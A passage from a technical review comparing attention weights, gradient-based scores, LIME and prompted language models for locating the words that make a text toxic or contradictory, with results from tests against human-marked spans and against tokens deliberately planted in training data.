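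The correction is much larger for the tokens with the highest weights. Clark and colleagues had found that BERT's heads put very large weights on the CLS token, commas, full stops, and SEP, a special token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found the same weights, but the tokens contributed little because their vectors are short where the weights are large. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for SEP, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This is probably because a head must distribute a total weight of 1 even when the text contains nothing relevant to it, and a token with a short vector can receive that weight with little effect on the result.

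These weights can make the above-average rule miss the offending word. Suppose a head gives SEP a weight of 0.8, "idiot" 0.1 and each of five other words 0.02. The average over all seven tokens is about 0.14, so the rule selects only SEP. If the program leaves SEP out, the average falls to about 0.03 and the rule selects "idiot". A program can easily drop special tokens, but commas and full stops are harder to drop because they are part of the text.

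Raw weights may also overrate common words. Kobayashi and colleagues found that rarer words tend to have longer vectors. A word's frequency rank had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of f(x), but only 0.06 with the attention weight. BERT apparently reduces the influence of words such as "the" by shortening their vectors, which the weights don't reflect. The model they measured had not been trained to detect toxicity or contradiction, and such training may change the pattern.

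Weighting by vector length corrects only the sum within one layer. A long vector may still point in a direction that later layers ignore.

### When a position no longer stands for its word

In the penultimate layer of a 12-layer scorer, the vector at "waiter" has already passed through ten layers, and each may have mixed in information about the insult "idiot". If the CLS token gives "waiter" a large weight in this layer, it may be drawing on that information.

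In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) studied attention weights in a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. In their examples, the weights were almost uniform above the third layer. They also compared the weights from the CLS token, averaged over heads, with the effect of blanking out each word. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.20 in the fifth.

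Their remedy, attention rollout, follows the weights back to the input. Each layer's matrix of weights A first becomes

Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

where I is the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection by letting each position keep half of its own vector. The product of these matrices over all layers gives the share of each input token in the final CLS vector.

In an example with two layers and three tokens, the CLS token in the second layer gives a weight of 0.2 to itself, 0.2 to "idiot" and 0.6 to "waiter", so "waiter" has a higher raw weight than "idiot". In the first layer, "waiter" gives 0.8 to "idiot" and 0.2 to itself, while the other two tokens give all their weight to themselves. After the adjustment, the CLS token's second-layer weights are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and "waiter" consists of 0.4 "idiot" and 0.6 "waiter". The CLS token therefore receives 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.22 from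 "idiot" and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 from "waiter", so "idiot" now ranks above "waiter".

Rollout raised the correlation with blanking out to 0.70 in the fifth layer and 0.71 in the sixth. Abnar and Zuidema also tried attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could pass from each word to the CLS token. It gave similar results but took far longer on long texts. The gains nearly disappeared when they tested a small BERT-type model trained to judge sentiment and compared the scores with gradients instead of blanking out. The highest correlations were 0.12 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Sentiment is much closer to toxicity than verb agreement is, so the lower figures are probably the better guide for localisation.

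Rollout uses only attention weights, so it still ignores the value vectors. It also assumes that the residual connection always supplies half of each new vector. In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) addressed both problems by measuring how much each token contributes to each position, accounting for the value vectors, the actual size of the residual connection and both normalisation steps. They then used rollout to combine the layers. They left out the direct effect of the feed-forward network because it is non-linear, so they couldn't divide its output among the tokens.

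The table shows how their results for BERT changed as they added each component. The numbers are average rank correlations with an unsigned form of gradient times input, for classifiers of sentiment, inference (whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another) and hate speech. All rows use rollout to combine the layers.

| What the method includes | Sentiment | Inference | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
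| Weights only | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Weights and a fixed half for the residual | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Weights and value vectors | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| The same with the measured residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Most of the improvement comes from value vectors and an accurate residual. Adding only the first normalisation step ruins the result, apparently because its few very large weights counteract those of the second. Combining layers also matters. For sentiment, the same measurements from the last layer alone correlated at 0.41 with gradient times input.

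GlobEnc's high correlations show that a more complete account of attention comes closer to a gradient method. Because the gradient scores are the standard in this comparison, it can't show that GlobEnc finds the responsible words better than the gradient method does.

### No sign and no class

An attention weight is never negative, so it can't show whether a token raises or lowers the energy. In "lovable idiot", both words may receive large weights even if one raises the energy and the other lowers it. The gradient norm has the same weakness, but attention weights also don't depend on which class the user wants to explain. A contradiction checker's weights, for example, are the same for all three of its classes.

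The gradient norm can differ between classes, which gives it an advantage over attention weights on this task. With only two classes, such as toxic and non-toxic, it loses this advantage because the gradient norms for the two classes differ only by a factor that is the same for every word.

Multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight gives a signed value specific to that class. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and the derivatives of the energy with respect to those weights are −2 and 1. The products are −1 and 0.3. More weight on the first token would lower the energy, so only the second is a candidate for editing.

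Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, developed a fuller version. They replace the raw weight with a relevance score, obtained by passing the verdict back through the network and dividing it among the inputs of each layer. They multiply this score by the gradient, set negative products to zero, average over heads and combine the layers as rollout does. Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, also combined attention with its gradients to explain BERT.

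Chefer and colleagues tested what the gradient adds by removing it from their method and measuring how well the reduced version picked out objects in pictures. The share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 79.7% to 77.7%, still above the 73.5% for rollout and 67.8% for raw attention. Most of the gain over rollout in that test therefore came from other parts of the method.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested whether the signs of the scores were correct. For each input, they replaced the part with the largest score and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction the score indicated. Across six tasks, raw attention was among the worst of nine methods, and multiplying it by the gradient greatly reduced the errors. However, the transformers they tested answered questions about pictures,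 and their text-only models were older designs with a single attention mechanism.

All these gradient-based repairs need a backward pass. A user willing to run one could also compute the gradient norm or gradient times input, so attention times gradient is worth using only if it gives better results.

### Choosing a layer and combining heads

The formula for the token score doesn't specify which layer to use. LEWIS uses the penultimate layer, while Liu and colleagues use raw attention from the last. Either choice leaves out part of the path from the words to the classifier's output. With the penultimate layer, the score misses whatever the CLS token collects in the last layer. The choice can matter a lot, as the range from 0.69 to −0.11 in Abnar and Zuidema's model shows. When Chefer and colleagues applied their own method to a single layer, it labelled 78.3% of pixels correctly near the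 output and only 60.3% near the input.

Another option is to take the maximum over heads instead of the average. Heads often concentrate on different tokens, and averaging can hide a head that responds to insults. If one head of 12 gives "idiot" a weight of 0.6 and the others give it 0.05 each, the average is below 0.1, but the maximum is 0.6. However, if one head always puts a large weight on the previous sentence's full stop, the maximum gives that full stop a high score even if later layers don't use the head's output.

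A user could try every layer on texts with marked spans and keep the best layer. That would probably improve the results, but it would bring back the work of marking spans for each new constraint. The gradient norm requires fewer choices because it covers all layers and heads at once.

### A model simple enough to solve

In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) derived the exact relation between attention weights and gradients in a small text classifier. The classifier has one multi-head attention layer, followed by a linear output layer that takes each head's output for the CLS token as input. It has no residual connections, and softmax is its only non-linear step.

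With a single head, let r_t be the logit that the classifier would produce if token t had all the weight. The actual logit is then g = Σ α_t r_t, and the gradient for token t is

∇g = α_t [a + (r_t − g) b]

The vectors a and b depend on the learned matrices and the CLS query, and are the same for every token. The a term is the effect of changing the information the token supplies. The b term is the effect of shifting weight towards or away from the token, which matters only if its r_t differs from the current logit.

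The whole gradient is multiplied by α_t, so a token with almost no weight has almost no gradient either. If every r_t were close to g, the gradient norm and the attention weight would rank the tokens identically. They diverge when a token's r_t is unusual. In the following invented example, a higher logit means a more toxic text, and a and b are perpendicular and of length 1:

| Token | waiter | idiot | today |
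|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight α | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Logit with all the weight, r | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Contribution αr | 0 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 1.03 | 0.24 |

The logit is 1.7, and nearly all of it comes from the insult, "idiot". The average attention weight is 0.33, so the above-average rule selects only "waiter", which is harmless and contributes nothing to the logit. The average gradient norm is 0.75, so the same rule applied to gradient norms selects both words.

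With several heads, the gradient averages over heads that may push the logit in opposite directions, while maximum attention uses only one head. Lopardo and colleagues say that average attention should correlate with the mean gradient and its L1 norm, but that the same doesn't hold for maximum attention and the L2 norm, the two signals in LASER-EDIT. But the theorem doesn't obviously distinguish the L1 norm from the L2 norm, because with one head each is α_t times the corresponding norm of the same vector.

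They also analysed LIME, a method that removes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the changes in the score. For long texts without repeated words, LIME's score for a token is about 1.5 times the difference between the token's contribution αr and that of a placeholder for an unknown word. If the placeholder contributes nothing, the three tokens score 0, 2.25 and 0.3, and the rule selects only "idiot". Unlike attention weights, both LIME and the gradient take account of the output layer.

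Lopardo and colleagues warn that these results may not hold for deeper networks, where approximation errors can build up. In their example, a six-layer classifier judged one negative film review. The correlation between LIME's scores and the average first-layer attention was −0.42, or 0.67 when they ignored the signs of LIME's scores. For this review, the attention weights showed roughly which words mattered, but not whether they counted for or against the verdict.

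### The case for using gradients instead

Bastings and Filippova argue that researchers should stop using attention to find the important words in an input. They observe that most papers on the subject aim to learn which input tokens mattered most for a prediction, and that the user is usually a model developer who needs a faithful answer. Input saliency methods, such as gradient times input and integrated gradients, were designed for this and usually cover the whole computation from embeddings to output. An attention weight describes one point in that computation, where the vectors may already contain information from other words. Using attention instead of saliency saves only a backward pass, which is fast. Researchers had also been testing attention by comparing it with gradients, which raises the question of why they didn't just use the gradients.

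The argument is convincing for the developer they describe, but it supports gradient times input more than it supports the gradient norm. By their own definitions, the gradient norm measures sensitivity, not saliency. In the example above, it gave "waiter" a high score although the word contributed nothing to the logit.

Bastings and Filippova accept that attention may be useful for a different user with a different goal, and the best reply to them is that an automatic editor is such a user. It needs a short list of words that includes the ones to change, even if the list describes the scorer's reasoning poorly. Attention could work well for this in practice. It may also pick out offending words that the gradient norm misses, provided that the chosen heads respond to such words at all. If two insults have pushed a later part of the scorer into its flat region, their gradients fall to zero,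 but their attention weights from earlier in the computation do not change.

How much attention weights affect the verdict may also depend on the constraint. Bastings and Filippova cite work by Vashishth and colleagues, who found that random attention weights barely harm the classification of single texts, whereas uniform weights badly damage translation, which relates one text to another. A contradiction checker also has to relate two texts, so its attention weights may matter more than those of a toxicity classifier, and results for one need not apply to the other.

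## Tests against spans marked by people

One way to test a localisation method is to have people mark the words responsible for a violation and count how many the method also selects. Son and colleagues made the most direct comparison of gradient norms and attention weights. They computed both from the same scorers and checked the selected words against two sets of human marks.

### Toxic continuations

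Their first test set, ToxicSpans, has 115 short texts written by GPT-2 Large, an early language model, each continuing a prompt from a collection designed to test models for toxic output. The researchers kept only texts that an outside toxicity service rated at 0.5 or higher. Eighteen students in a data science programme marked the toxic words, with two or three students per text. A word counts as toxic if at least half of that text's annotators marked it, which means one of two or two of three.

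Annotators had to mark the smallest necessary span, using their immediate judgement and without considering how an editor might change it. They had to leave ambiguous texts unmarked and explain why. This probably favours open insults, which should be the easiest violations to locate. An average text has 23 tokens and one marked span of about three tokens.

The gradient norm had a recall of 0.753 on this set and attention had 0.743, a difference well within chance. The marked spans add up to about 115 × 2.88 ≈ 331 tokens, so the gap of 0.010 amounts to about three tokens. The evidence for the gradient norm would be strongest if it found three marked tokens that attention missed and missed none that attention found. Even then, if the two signals were equally good, all three tokens would favor the same signal one time in four. The evidence is weaker still if each signal found some tokens that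 the other missed, which is more likely.

Both signals did much better than random selection. The gradient norm had a recall of 0.753 and a precision of 0.492, so it selected about 1.5 times as many words as the annotators marked (0.753/0.492), or four to five tokens per text. Choosing that many tokens at random would find only about a fifth of the marked ones.

### Contradictory sentences

The second set, InconsistentSpans, has 300 pairs of a premise and a hypothesis that contradicts it. Son and colleagues drew 100 pairs from each of three standard datasets, SNLI, MNLI and ANLI. Three students marked the contradictory words in every pair, and a word counted if at least two of them marked it. The average hypothesis has 12 tokens, with one marked span of three tokens.

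Here the gradient norm had a recall of 0.666, against 0.338 for attention, so it found nearly 300 more of the roughly 900 marked tokens. Words in the same sentence aren't independent, so a more cautious estimate treats each hypothesis as a single observation. The gap is still more than eight times its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

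Picking four of the 12 tokens in an average hypothesis at random would give an expected recall of 0.33. If the above-average rule selected about four tokens per hypothesis, attention did no better than random choice. The gradient norm did better than picking seven tokens at random, the most that the cap allows, which would give an expected recall of 0.58.

Attention may have failed here because a word in the hypothesis is wrong only in relation to the premise. The scorer has to compare the two sentences before the CLS token can collect the result, and by then the result may be stored at another position, such as a premise word or a full stop. The gradient norm follows the computation back to the embeddings, while an attention weight shows only where the CLS token collected information in one layer. This is conjecture, because the paper doesn't test why attention failed. The two scorers also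 differ in more than their constraints, since the contradiction scorer is a larger model and was trained on far more data (1.1 million pairs) than the toxicity scorer.

### Ranking the words, and training on graded labels

Recall doesn't depend on the order in which a method ranks the words it selects. In the 2024 version of the work, Son and Lee scored the ranking on 115 toxic texts of the same kind using mean average precision. Words are ranked from the highest token score down, and the precision at each marked word is the share of words up to and including that word that are marked. A text's average precision is the average of these shares, and mean average precision is the mean over all texts.

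Suppose a text has two marked words. If a method ranks them first and third, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 ≈ 0.83. If it ranks them fifth and sixth, its average precision is (1/5 + 2/6)/2 ≈ 0.27. Both rankings have perfect recall among the top six words, but a moderator who looks only at the top highlighted word would prefer the first ranking.

Son and Lee also compared a scorer trained on graded labels with one trained on yes-or-no labels.

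| Training labels | Signal | Precision in top six | Recall in top six | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | Gradient norm | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Graded | Attention | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Yes-or-no | Gradient norm | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Yes-or-no | Attention | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With graded labels, the two signals had equal recall, but the gradient norm ranked the toxic words higher. Assuming, as a guess, that the difference between the signals had a standard deviation of 0.3 across texts, the ranking gap of 0.08 would be nearly three standard errors, so it is more likely to be real than the gap in recall. The ranking gap matters little to an editor who changes all six words regardless of their order.

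Graded labels improved every figure in the table, raising mean average precision by 0.06 for the gradient norm and 0.02 for attention. A scorer may have to be more sensitive to particular words to distinguish a comment that 40% of annotators called toxic from one that 60% called toxic, but the experiment doesn't show whether this explains the improvement. The improvements are small for a test of 115 texts, especially in recall, and another training run might give a different result.

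### Locating a whole question-answer pair

Attention did better when the task was to find a faulty question-answer pair instead of a word. Son and colleagues took 300 contradictory sets of short questions and answers about pictures from Set-LConVQA. In one set, an answer says there is a tree on the sidewalk, but two others deny that there is a tree or a sidewalk. The correct solution is the smallest group of pairs whose removal makes the rest consistent, which here is the two denials. Exact match is the share of sets for which a method selects exactly that group, so finding only one of the two denials counts as a failure.

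Each pair's score is the average or the median of its token scores, and the program keeps removing the highest-scoring pair until the scorer accepts the rest.

| Pair score | Exact match | Sets solved, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.967 | 290 |
| Median gradient norm | 0.780 | 234 |
| Average gradient norm | 0.510 | 153 |
| Median attention | 0.443 | 133 |

Attention is both the best and the worst signal in this table, depending on how the program combines the token scores. An average can be high because of one large value, while a median reflects the typical token. The following invented scores for a faulty pair and a sound pair, each with four tokens, would produce the same pattern:

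| Signal | Pair | Token scores | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Faulty | 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.015 |
| Attention | Sound | 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient norm | Faulty | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient norm | Sound | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.15 |

In this example, attention gives a large weight to one token of the faulty pair, so only the average finds that pair. The gradient norm is moderately high throughout the faulty pair but has one very large value in the sound pair, so only the median finds the faulty pair. The real scores may or may not look like this.

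Another conjecture could explain why attention did well here and badly on contradictory words. A pair counts as found no matter which of its tokens receives the weight. If the CLS token collects the contradiction from "sidewalk" or a question mark instead of from the answer "no", attention misses the contradictory word but still identifies the right pair. Son and colleagues didn't test this either. The scorer for these sets was also trained differently, which may account for part of the reversal.

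The selection of settings favoured attention. The candidates were 12 attention layers plus the gradient norm, each with two ways of combining token scores, which makes 26 configurations. The selected configuration, average attention in the 11th layer, had the highest exact match on Set-LConVQA evaluation data. Attention accounted for 24 of the configurations and the gradient norm for only two, so attention had more chances to score well. Choosing the highest-scoring of several similar layers might add a few percentage points by luck, but it can't account for a lead of 56 sets. The more practical problem is that a user with a new constraint needs sets with known faulty pairs to find the right layer.

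The best configuration may not carry over to other data. For Set-SNLI, which contains contradictory sets of sentences, the same kind of search chose the median attention in the 12th layer, although the median was the worst choice for attention on Set-LConVQA. The labels for the Set-SNLI search were coarse, marking every sentence in a contradictory set as faulty. It is also unclear how deep the 11th layer is, because the paper describes the model as RoBERTa-large with 12 layers, but the standard RoBERTa-large has 24, which would put the 11th layer near the middle.

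To edit these sets, Son and colleagues use attention to pick the pair and then the gradient norm to pick the words to change within it. They had no marked words for these sets, so they based their choice of the gradient norm on the results for toxic and contradictory spans.

### Asking a language model for the words

A user can also describe the constraint to a general-purpose language model and ask it to list the words that violate it. Son and colleagues tried this with four models, giving each model instructions and five examples. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered directly, as did GPT-5.4, which they ran without reasoning to save money.

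On toxic spans, Qwen2.5-7B and the gradient norm had almost the same recall (0.757 and 0.753), but Qwen2.5-7B had higher precision (0.561 against 0.492). On contradictions, the scorers also had lower precision than the language models, and modestly lower recall. On question-answer pairs, the scorer was nearly perfect. GPT-5 mini was the only language model that did well on all three tasks, but it was slow. The scorers were at least ten times faster.

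A moderator who wants few false highlights may therefore do better with a prompted model, while someone with many texts to process has good reason to use a scorer. Scorers also have to be trained. The toxicity scorer took about four hours to train on one graphics card, and the contradiction scorer took about a day and a half. Both needed large labelled datasets, whereas a prompted model can start on a new constraint as soon as someone writes the instructions.

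The comparison with the language models slightly favors the scorers, because the researchers had used the same marked spans to choose between the gradient norm and attention. GPT-5.4 might also have done better with reasoning turned on.

### RECAST: attention against integrated gradients

Wright, Shaikh and colleagues (2021) built *RECAST*, a writing tool that underlines the words that make a comment toxic and suggests alternatives as the user types. Its scorer is a BERT model trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. To decide how to select the words to underline, they compared the CLS token's attention, averaged over the heads of the last layer, with integrated gradients, and found a similar near-tie. They didn't test the gradient norm.

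The researchers marked the toxic words in 50 comments themselves. The overlap with their marks was 0.87 ± 0.07 for attention and 0.86 ± 0.06 for integrated gradients (95% confidence intervals). They chose attention because it took 99 milliseconds per batch, while integrated gradients took 1,880. This difference is little guide to the speed of the gradient norm, which needs only one backward pass, while integrated gradients needs many.

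Their measure of overlap is generous:

overlap = |X ∩ Y| / min(|X|, |Y|)

X is the set of words that the method flagged and Y is the set that people marked. Because the formula divides by the size of the smaller set, a method gets the maximum score of 1 if it flags ten words and the only marked word is among them, or if it flags just one of ten marked words. A method can therefore score high despite poor precision or poor recall, so 0.87 isn't comparable with the recall of 0.743 for attention on ToxicSpans.

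Wright and colleagues also set the cut-off for attention by hand, to match human marks as closely as possible. They then set the cut-off for integrated gradients at the same percentile of its own scores instead of tuning it separately, which may have favored attention. On nearly 8,000 comments, the overlap between the words flagged by the two methods was 0.82, so the methods also mostly agreed with each other, at least by this generous measure.

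### Detectors that learn from marked spans

A recall of about 0.75 is easier to judge beside the results of detectors trained on marked words. Arshad, Saleem and Hussain (2026) trained one for Urdu in *MUTEX*. Their dataset has 14,342 texts from social media, news sites and YouTube, and annotators labelled each word as the beginning of a toxic span, a later part of one, or neither. The detector combines a multilingual encoder with a final layer that learns which labels tend to follow one another, so it produces well-formed spans.

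The annotators' agreement was high. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Its value was 0.82, and 1 would be perfect agreement. Even so, the detector reached an F1 score of only 60%. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high.

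English detectors have done somewhat better. SemEval-2021 Task 5, a competition on finding toxic spans in English comments, established a standard way of scoring predicted spans. Arshad and colleagues report F1 scores of 65–70% on its benchmark and 71.1% for the best later results. The scores are calculated over individual characters, so a detector that finds part of a span receives partial credit.

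The gradient norm's precision and recall on ToxicSpans give an F1 of roughly 0.60, about the same as the Urdu detector's, although the scorer's training data had no marked words. The comparison is unfair to the Urdu detector because ToxicSpans contains only toxic texts, while 46% of the Urdu texts are harmless and any word the detector marks in them is an error. Urdu writers also mix in English and spell words in several ways. Still, the figures suggest that marked spans are hard to reproduce even with full training, so a localisation method that falls well short of perfect agreement isn't necessarily bad.

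### Training the gradient to fall on toxic words

*ToxiTrace* (Li, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested the signals on 2,533 Chinese texts with marked toxic spans, a much larger set than the English ones. Chinese models usually treat each character as a token, but an insult is often several characters long. Selecting the highest-scoring characters can therefore produce scattered fragments that a reader can't interpret.

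Their gradient-based token score differs slightly from those described so far. They multiply the embedding and its gradient number by number and take the length of the resulting vector:

s = ‖x ⊙ ∇ log p‖

where ⊙ stands for this multiplication and p is the scorer's probability for the label. For an embedding of (2, 1) and a gradient of (0.3, −0.4), the products are 0.6 and −0.4, so the score is about 0.72. The gradient norm would be 0.5, and gradient times input would be 0.2. Like the gradient norm, this score has no sign.

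The table shows their main results. A predicted span counts as correct for span F1 if it overlaps a marked span by more than half, while character F1 compares individual characters. The first four rows use a scorer trained only with labels on whole texts.

| Method | Span F1 (%) | Character F1 (%) | Time for the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, top 15% of tokens | 37.5 | 33.2 | 42 seconds |
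| Integrated gradients, top 15% | 59.1 | 49.9 | about 1.2 hours |
| Gradient score, top 15% | 52.3 | 43.0 | 2 minutes |
| Gradient score, contiguous spans | 65.1 | 55.2 | 2 minutes |
| ToxiTrace | 77.9 | 77.6 | 2 minutes |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.9 | 74.7 | 15 minutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.4 | 79.7 | about 1.5 hours |

Attention did much worse than the gradient score here, whereas the two did about equally well in the English tests on toxicity. This test used a different language, scorer and selection rule, and the paper doesn't separate their effects. Still, the result shows that the two methods don't always perform about equally well.

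The selection rule affected span F1 almost as much as the choice between attention and gradient scores. The contiguous-span method places span edges where the token scores rise or fall sharply. It scans the text in both directions and keeps the spans from both scans. On the same gradient scores, it raised span F1 by 13 percentage points over the top-15% rule. Under the top-15% rule, attention's span F1 was 15 points lower than the gradient score's. The researchers didn't report results for attention with the contiguous-span method, which might remove part of this deficit.

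ToxiTrace changes the scorer itself so that its gradients fall on toxic words. The scorer first learns from labels on whole texts. For each toxic text, Gemini 2.5 Pro then corrects the spans identified from the scorer's gradients. The corrected spans serve as training labels, so no person has to mark any words.

In the next stage, the scorer pays a penalty for each pair of a toxic token i and a non-toxic token j whose gradient norms are too close:

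penalty = max(0, g_j − g_i + 1)

where g is the gradient norm. If the toxic token has a norm of 2 and the non-toxic one has 0.5, the penalty is 0. If the toxic token's norm is only 1.2, the penalty is 0.3, and training will push the two norms further apart. A second penalty pushes the norms of non-toxic tokens towards the bottom of the text's range and those of toxic tokens towards the top. In parallel, the scorer learns to place each text's CLS vector near or away from written arguments that the text is or isn't toxic.

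Most of the improvement comes from the penalties on the gradients. Without them, span F1 fell from 77.9% to 65.2%, about where it was before the extra training. Leaving out the written arguments reduced it only to 75.2%. When the scorer used its own suggested spans without Gemini's corrections, span F1 was 72.0%, with higher precision but much lower recall. The scorer had apparently learned to recognise some obvious insults from whole-text labels but needed Gemini's corrections to find the rest. Its accuracy as a classifier rose slightly.

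These results show that developers can make gradients agree with people's marks, but this requires running a large language model over the training data once. Li and colleagues expect less need for this in English, where ordinary training often already concentrates gradients on the important words. The method also changes the scorer, so it is unsuitable for an auditor who wants to explain one already in use.

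### Agreement without the scorer

Qwen2.5-7B matched the gradient norm's recall on toxic spans, although the gradient norm is computed from the scorer and Qwen2.5-7B had no access to the scorer or its outputs. It therefore can't have explained those outputs. A fixed list of common insults might also do well on this test. Agreement with human marks measures plausibility, and a method can be plausible without being faithful to any model.

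A faithful method can also do badly if the scorer reacts to words that people wouldn't blame, as with the classifier that may have reacted to "black" in a news report. This makes the largest gap in these tests hard to interpret. If the contradiction scorer relied on the words that people marked, attention's recall of 0.338 means it missed most of the words that produced the verdict, but if the scorer relied on other words, attention may have identified them correctly. The gradient norm's higher recall makes the first possibility more likely, because it shows that the scorer was sensitive to many of the marked words. But sensitivity to a word doesn't establish that the word produced the verdict. To find out, a researcher needs a scorer built so that the words it relies on are known in advance, or has to change the words and see how the score responds.

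## Tests with planted causes

Human marks can't show which words a scorer relied on, but a researcher can plant a word for it to rely on. The researcher inserts an artificial word into some of the training texts and lets that word determine their labels, a rule known as a shortcut. If the trained scorer also follows this rule on new texts, the word drives its outputs there, and a faithful localisation method should give the word the highest score.

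Bastings and colleagues show why it is useful to know in advance which words caused a model's output. They applied four methods to a BERT model's classification of a film review containing the word "eastwood". The gradient norm gave that word the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in between. A developer who suspected that the model relied on actors' names couldn't tell from these results whether it did.

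### Planting a rule

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built an earlier test of this kind for image models. Bastings and colleagues built one for text, using three datasets. SST2 contains passages from film reviews, averaging about 20 tokens, and IMDB contains reviews about ten times as long. The third dataset consists of Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are labeled "toxic".

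To each dataset they added copies of existing texts with planted tokens, which made it 20% larger. The tokens were new symbols, such as "#0" and "#1", that occurred nowhere in the original texts. The researchers trained separate models on three rules:

- **Single word:** "#0" gives the text one label and "#1" gives it the other.
- **Word in context:** "#0" and "#1" have this effect only if a third planted token is also present.
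- **Ordered pair:** both "#0" and "#1" are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The two-token rules imitate a real behavior of BERT sentiment classifiers, which can largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The "3" means little without "out of 10". The researchers also put single tokens from these rules into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the models would not learn to treat one planted token as decisive.

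They then checked that the models had learned the rules. In a test set where every text contained a planted rule, the models were right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained only on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing, so the original wording did not help. Planting the rules lowered average accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points.

### Results for the gradient variants

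The main measure is precision among the k highest-scoring tokens, where k is the number of planted tokens that determine the label. If two planted tokens determine the label and a method ranks them first and fifth, its precision is 1/2. Bastings and colleagues also report how far down the ranking a user must go to find every planted token, which is five places in this example.

The table shows precision on the toxicity data for BERT and an LSTM (a recurrent network). Integrated gradients use the baseline that did best for each model, and LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each text.

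| Method | BERT, single word | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single word | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, L2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gradient norm, L1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Mean of derivatives | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
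| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

For BERT, both norms were nearly perfect. The comments contain real insults as well as planted tokens, so the norms had to rank the planted tokens above the insults to score this well. On the film datasets, precision was at least 0.96, except for the word-in-context rule in long reviews, where it was 0.87. In that case, the average depth needed to find both tokens still rounded to two, so a token that missed the top two usually came just below them. Results were similar when the researchers chose the planted rule to contradict each text's original label.

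Taking a plain mean of the same gradients, instead of a norm, cut BERT's precision by more than half. With the two-token rules on the toxicity data, a user would have to read about 70 tokens down the mean-based ranking to find both planted tokens, instead of two. For BERT, using either norm instead of the mean mattered far more than the choice between L1 and L2.

For the LSTM, gradient times input and integrated gradients did much better than the norms. On the two-token rules, the norms had a precision of about 0.5 in all three datasets, which is what a method gets if it finds only one token of each pair. The results for single words depended heavily on the dataset. The L2 norm scored 1.00 on long film reviews but only 0.37 on toxicity. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy, but did not test this.

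Success on a simple rule may not carry over to a more complex one either. In the LSTM, gradient times input found every planted word under the simple rule, but its precision fell to 0.35 for the word-in-context rule in long reviews. On average, both tokens appeared within the top 212 places of its ranking, compared with 161 for a random ordering, so the method must often have ranked one of them near the bottom. This could happen with a signed score if it treated that token as evidence against the verdict.

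These results favour the gradient norm for toxicity and contradiction scorers, most of which are closer to BERT than to an LSTM. But they come from one training run per model. The experiment also did not include attention weights, so it can't show whether the norm is better than attention.

### Attention on planted articles

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested attention on text in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They randomly assigned labels to 12,000 beer reviews, so nothing in the original wording could predict the labels. They changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. An LSTM with a single attention mechanism reached over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles.

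The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Over 11 training runs, their share of the attention averaged 10.3%. If attention reflected the cause of the verdict, nearly all of it should have gone to the articles.

In a second experiment, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. Those in the other half were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. One model put almost all its attention on the informative articles, but ten more training runs did not repeat this. When the informative articles were in the first half, they received an average of 15.9% of the attention over the 11 runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. All the models were over 97% accurate, so attention can vary greatly between scorers that perform equally well.

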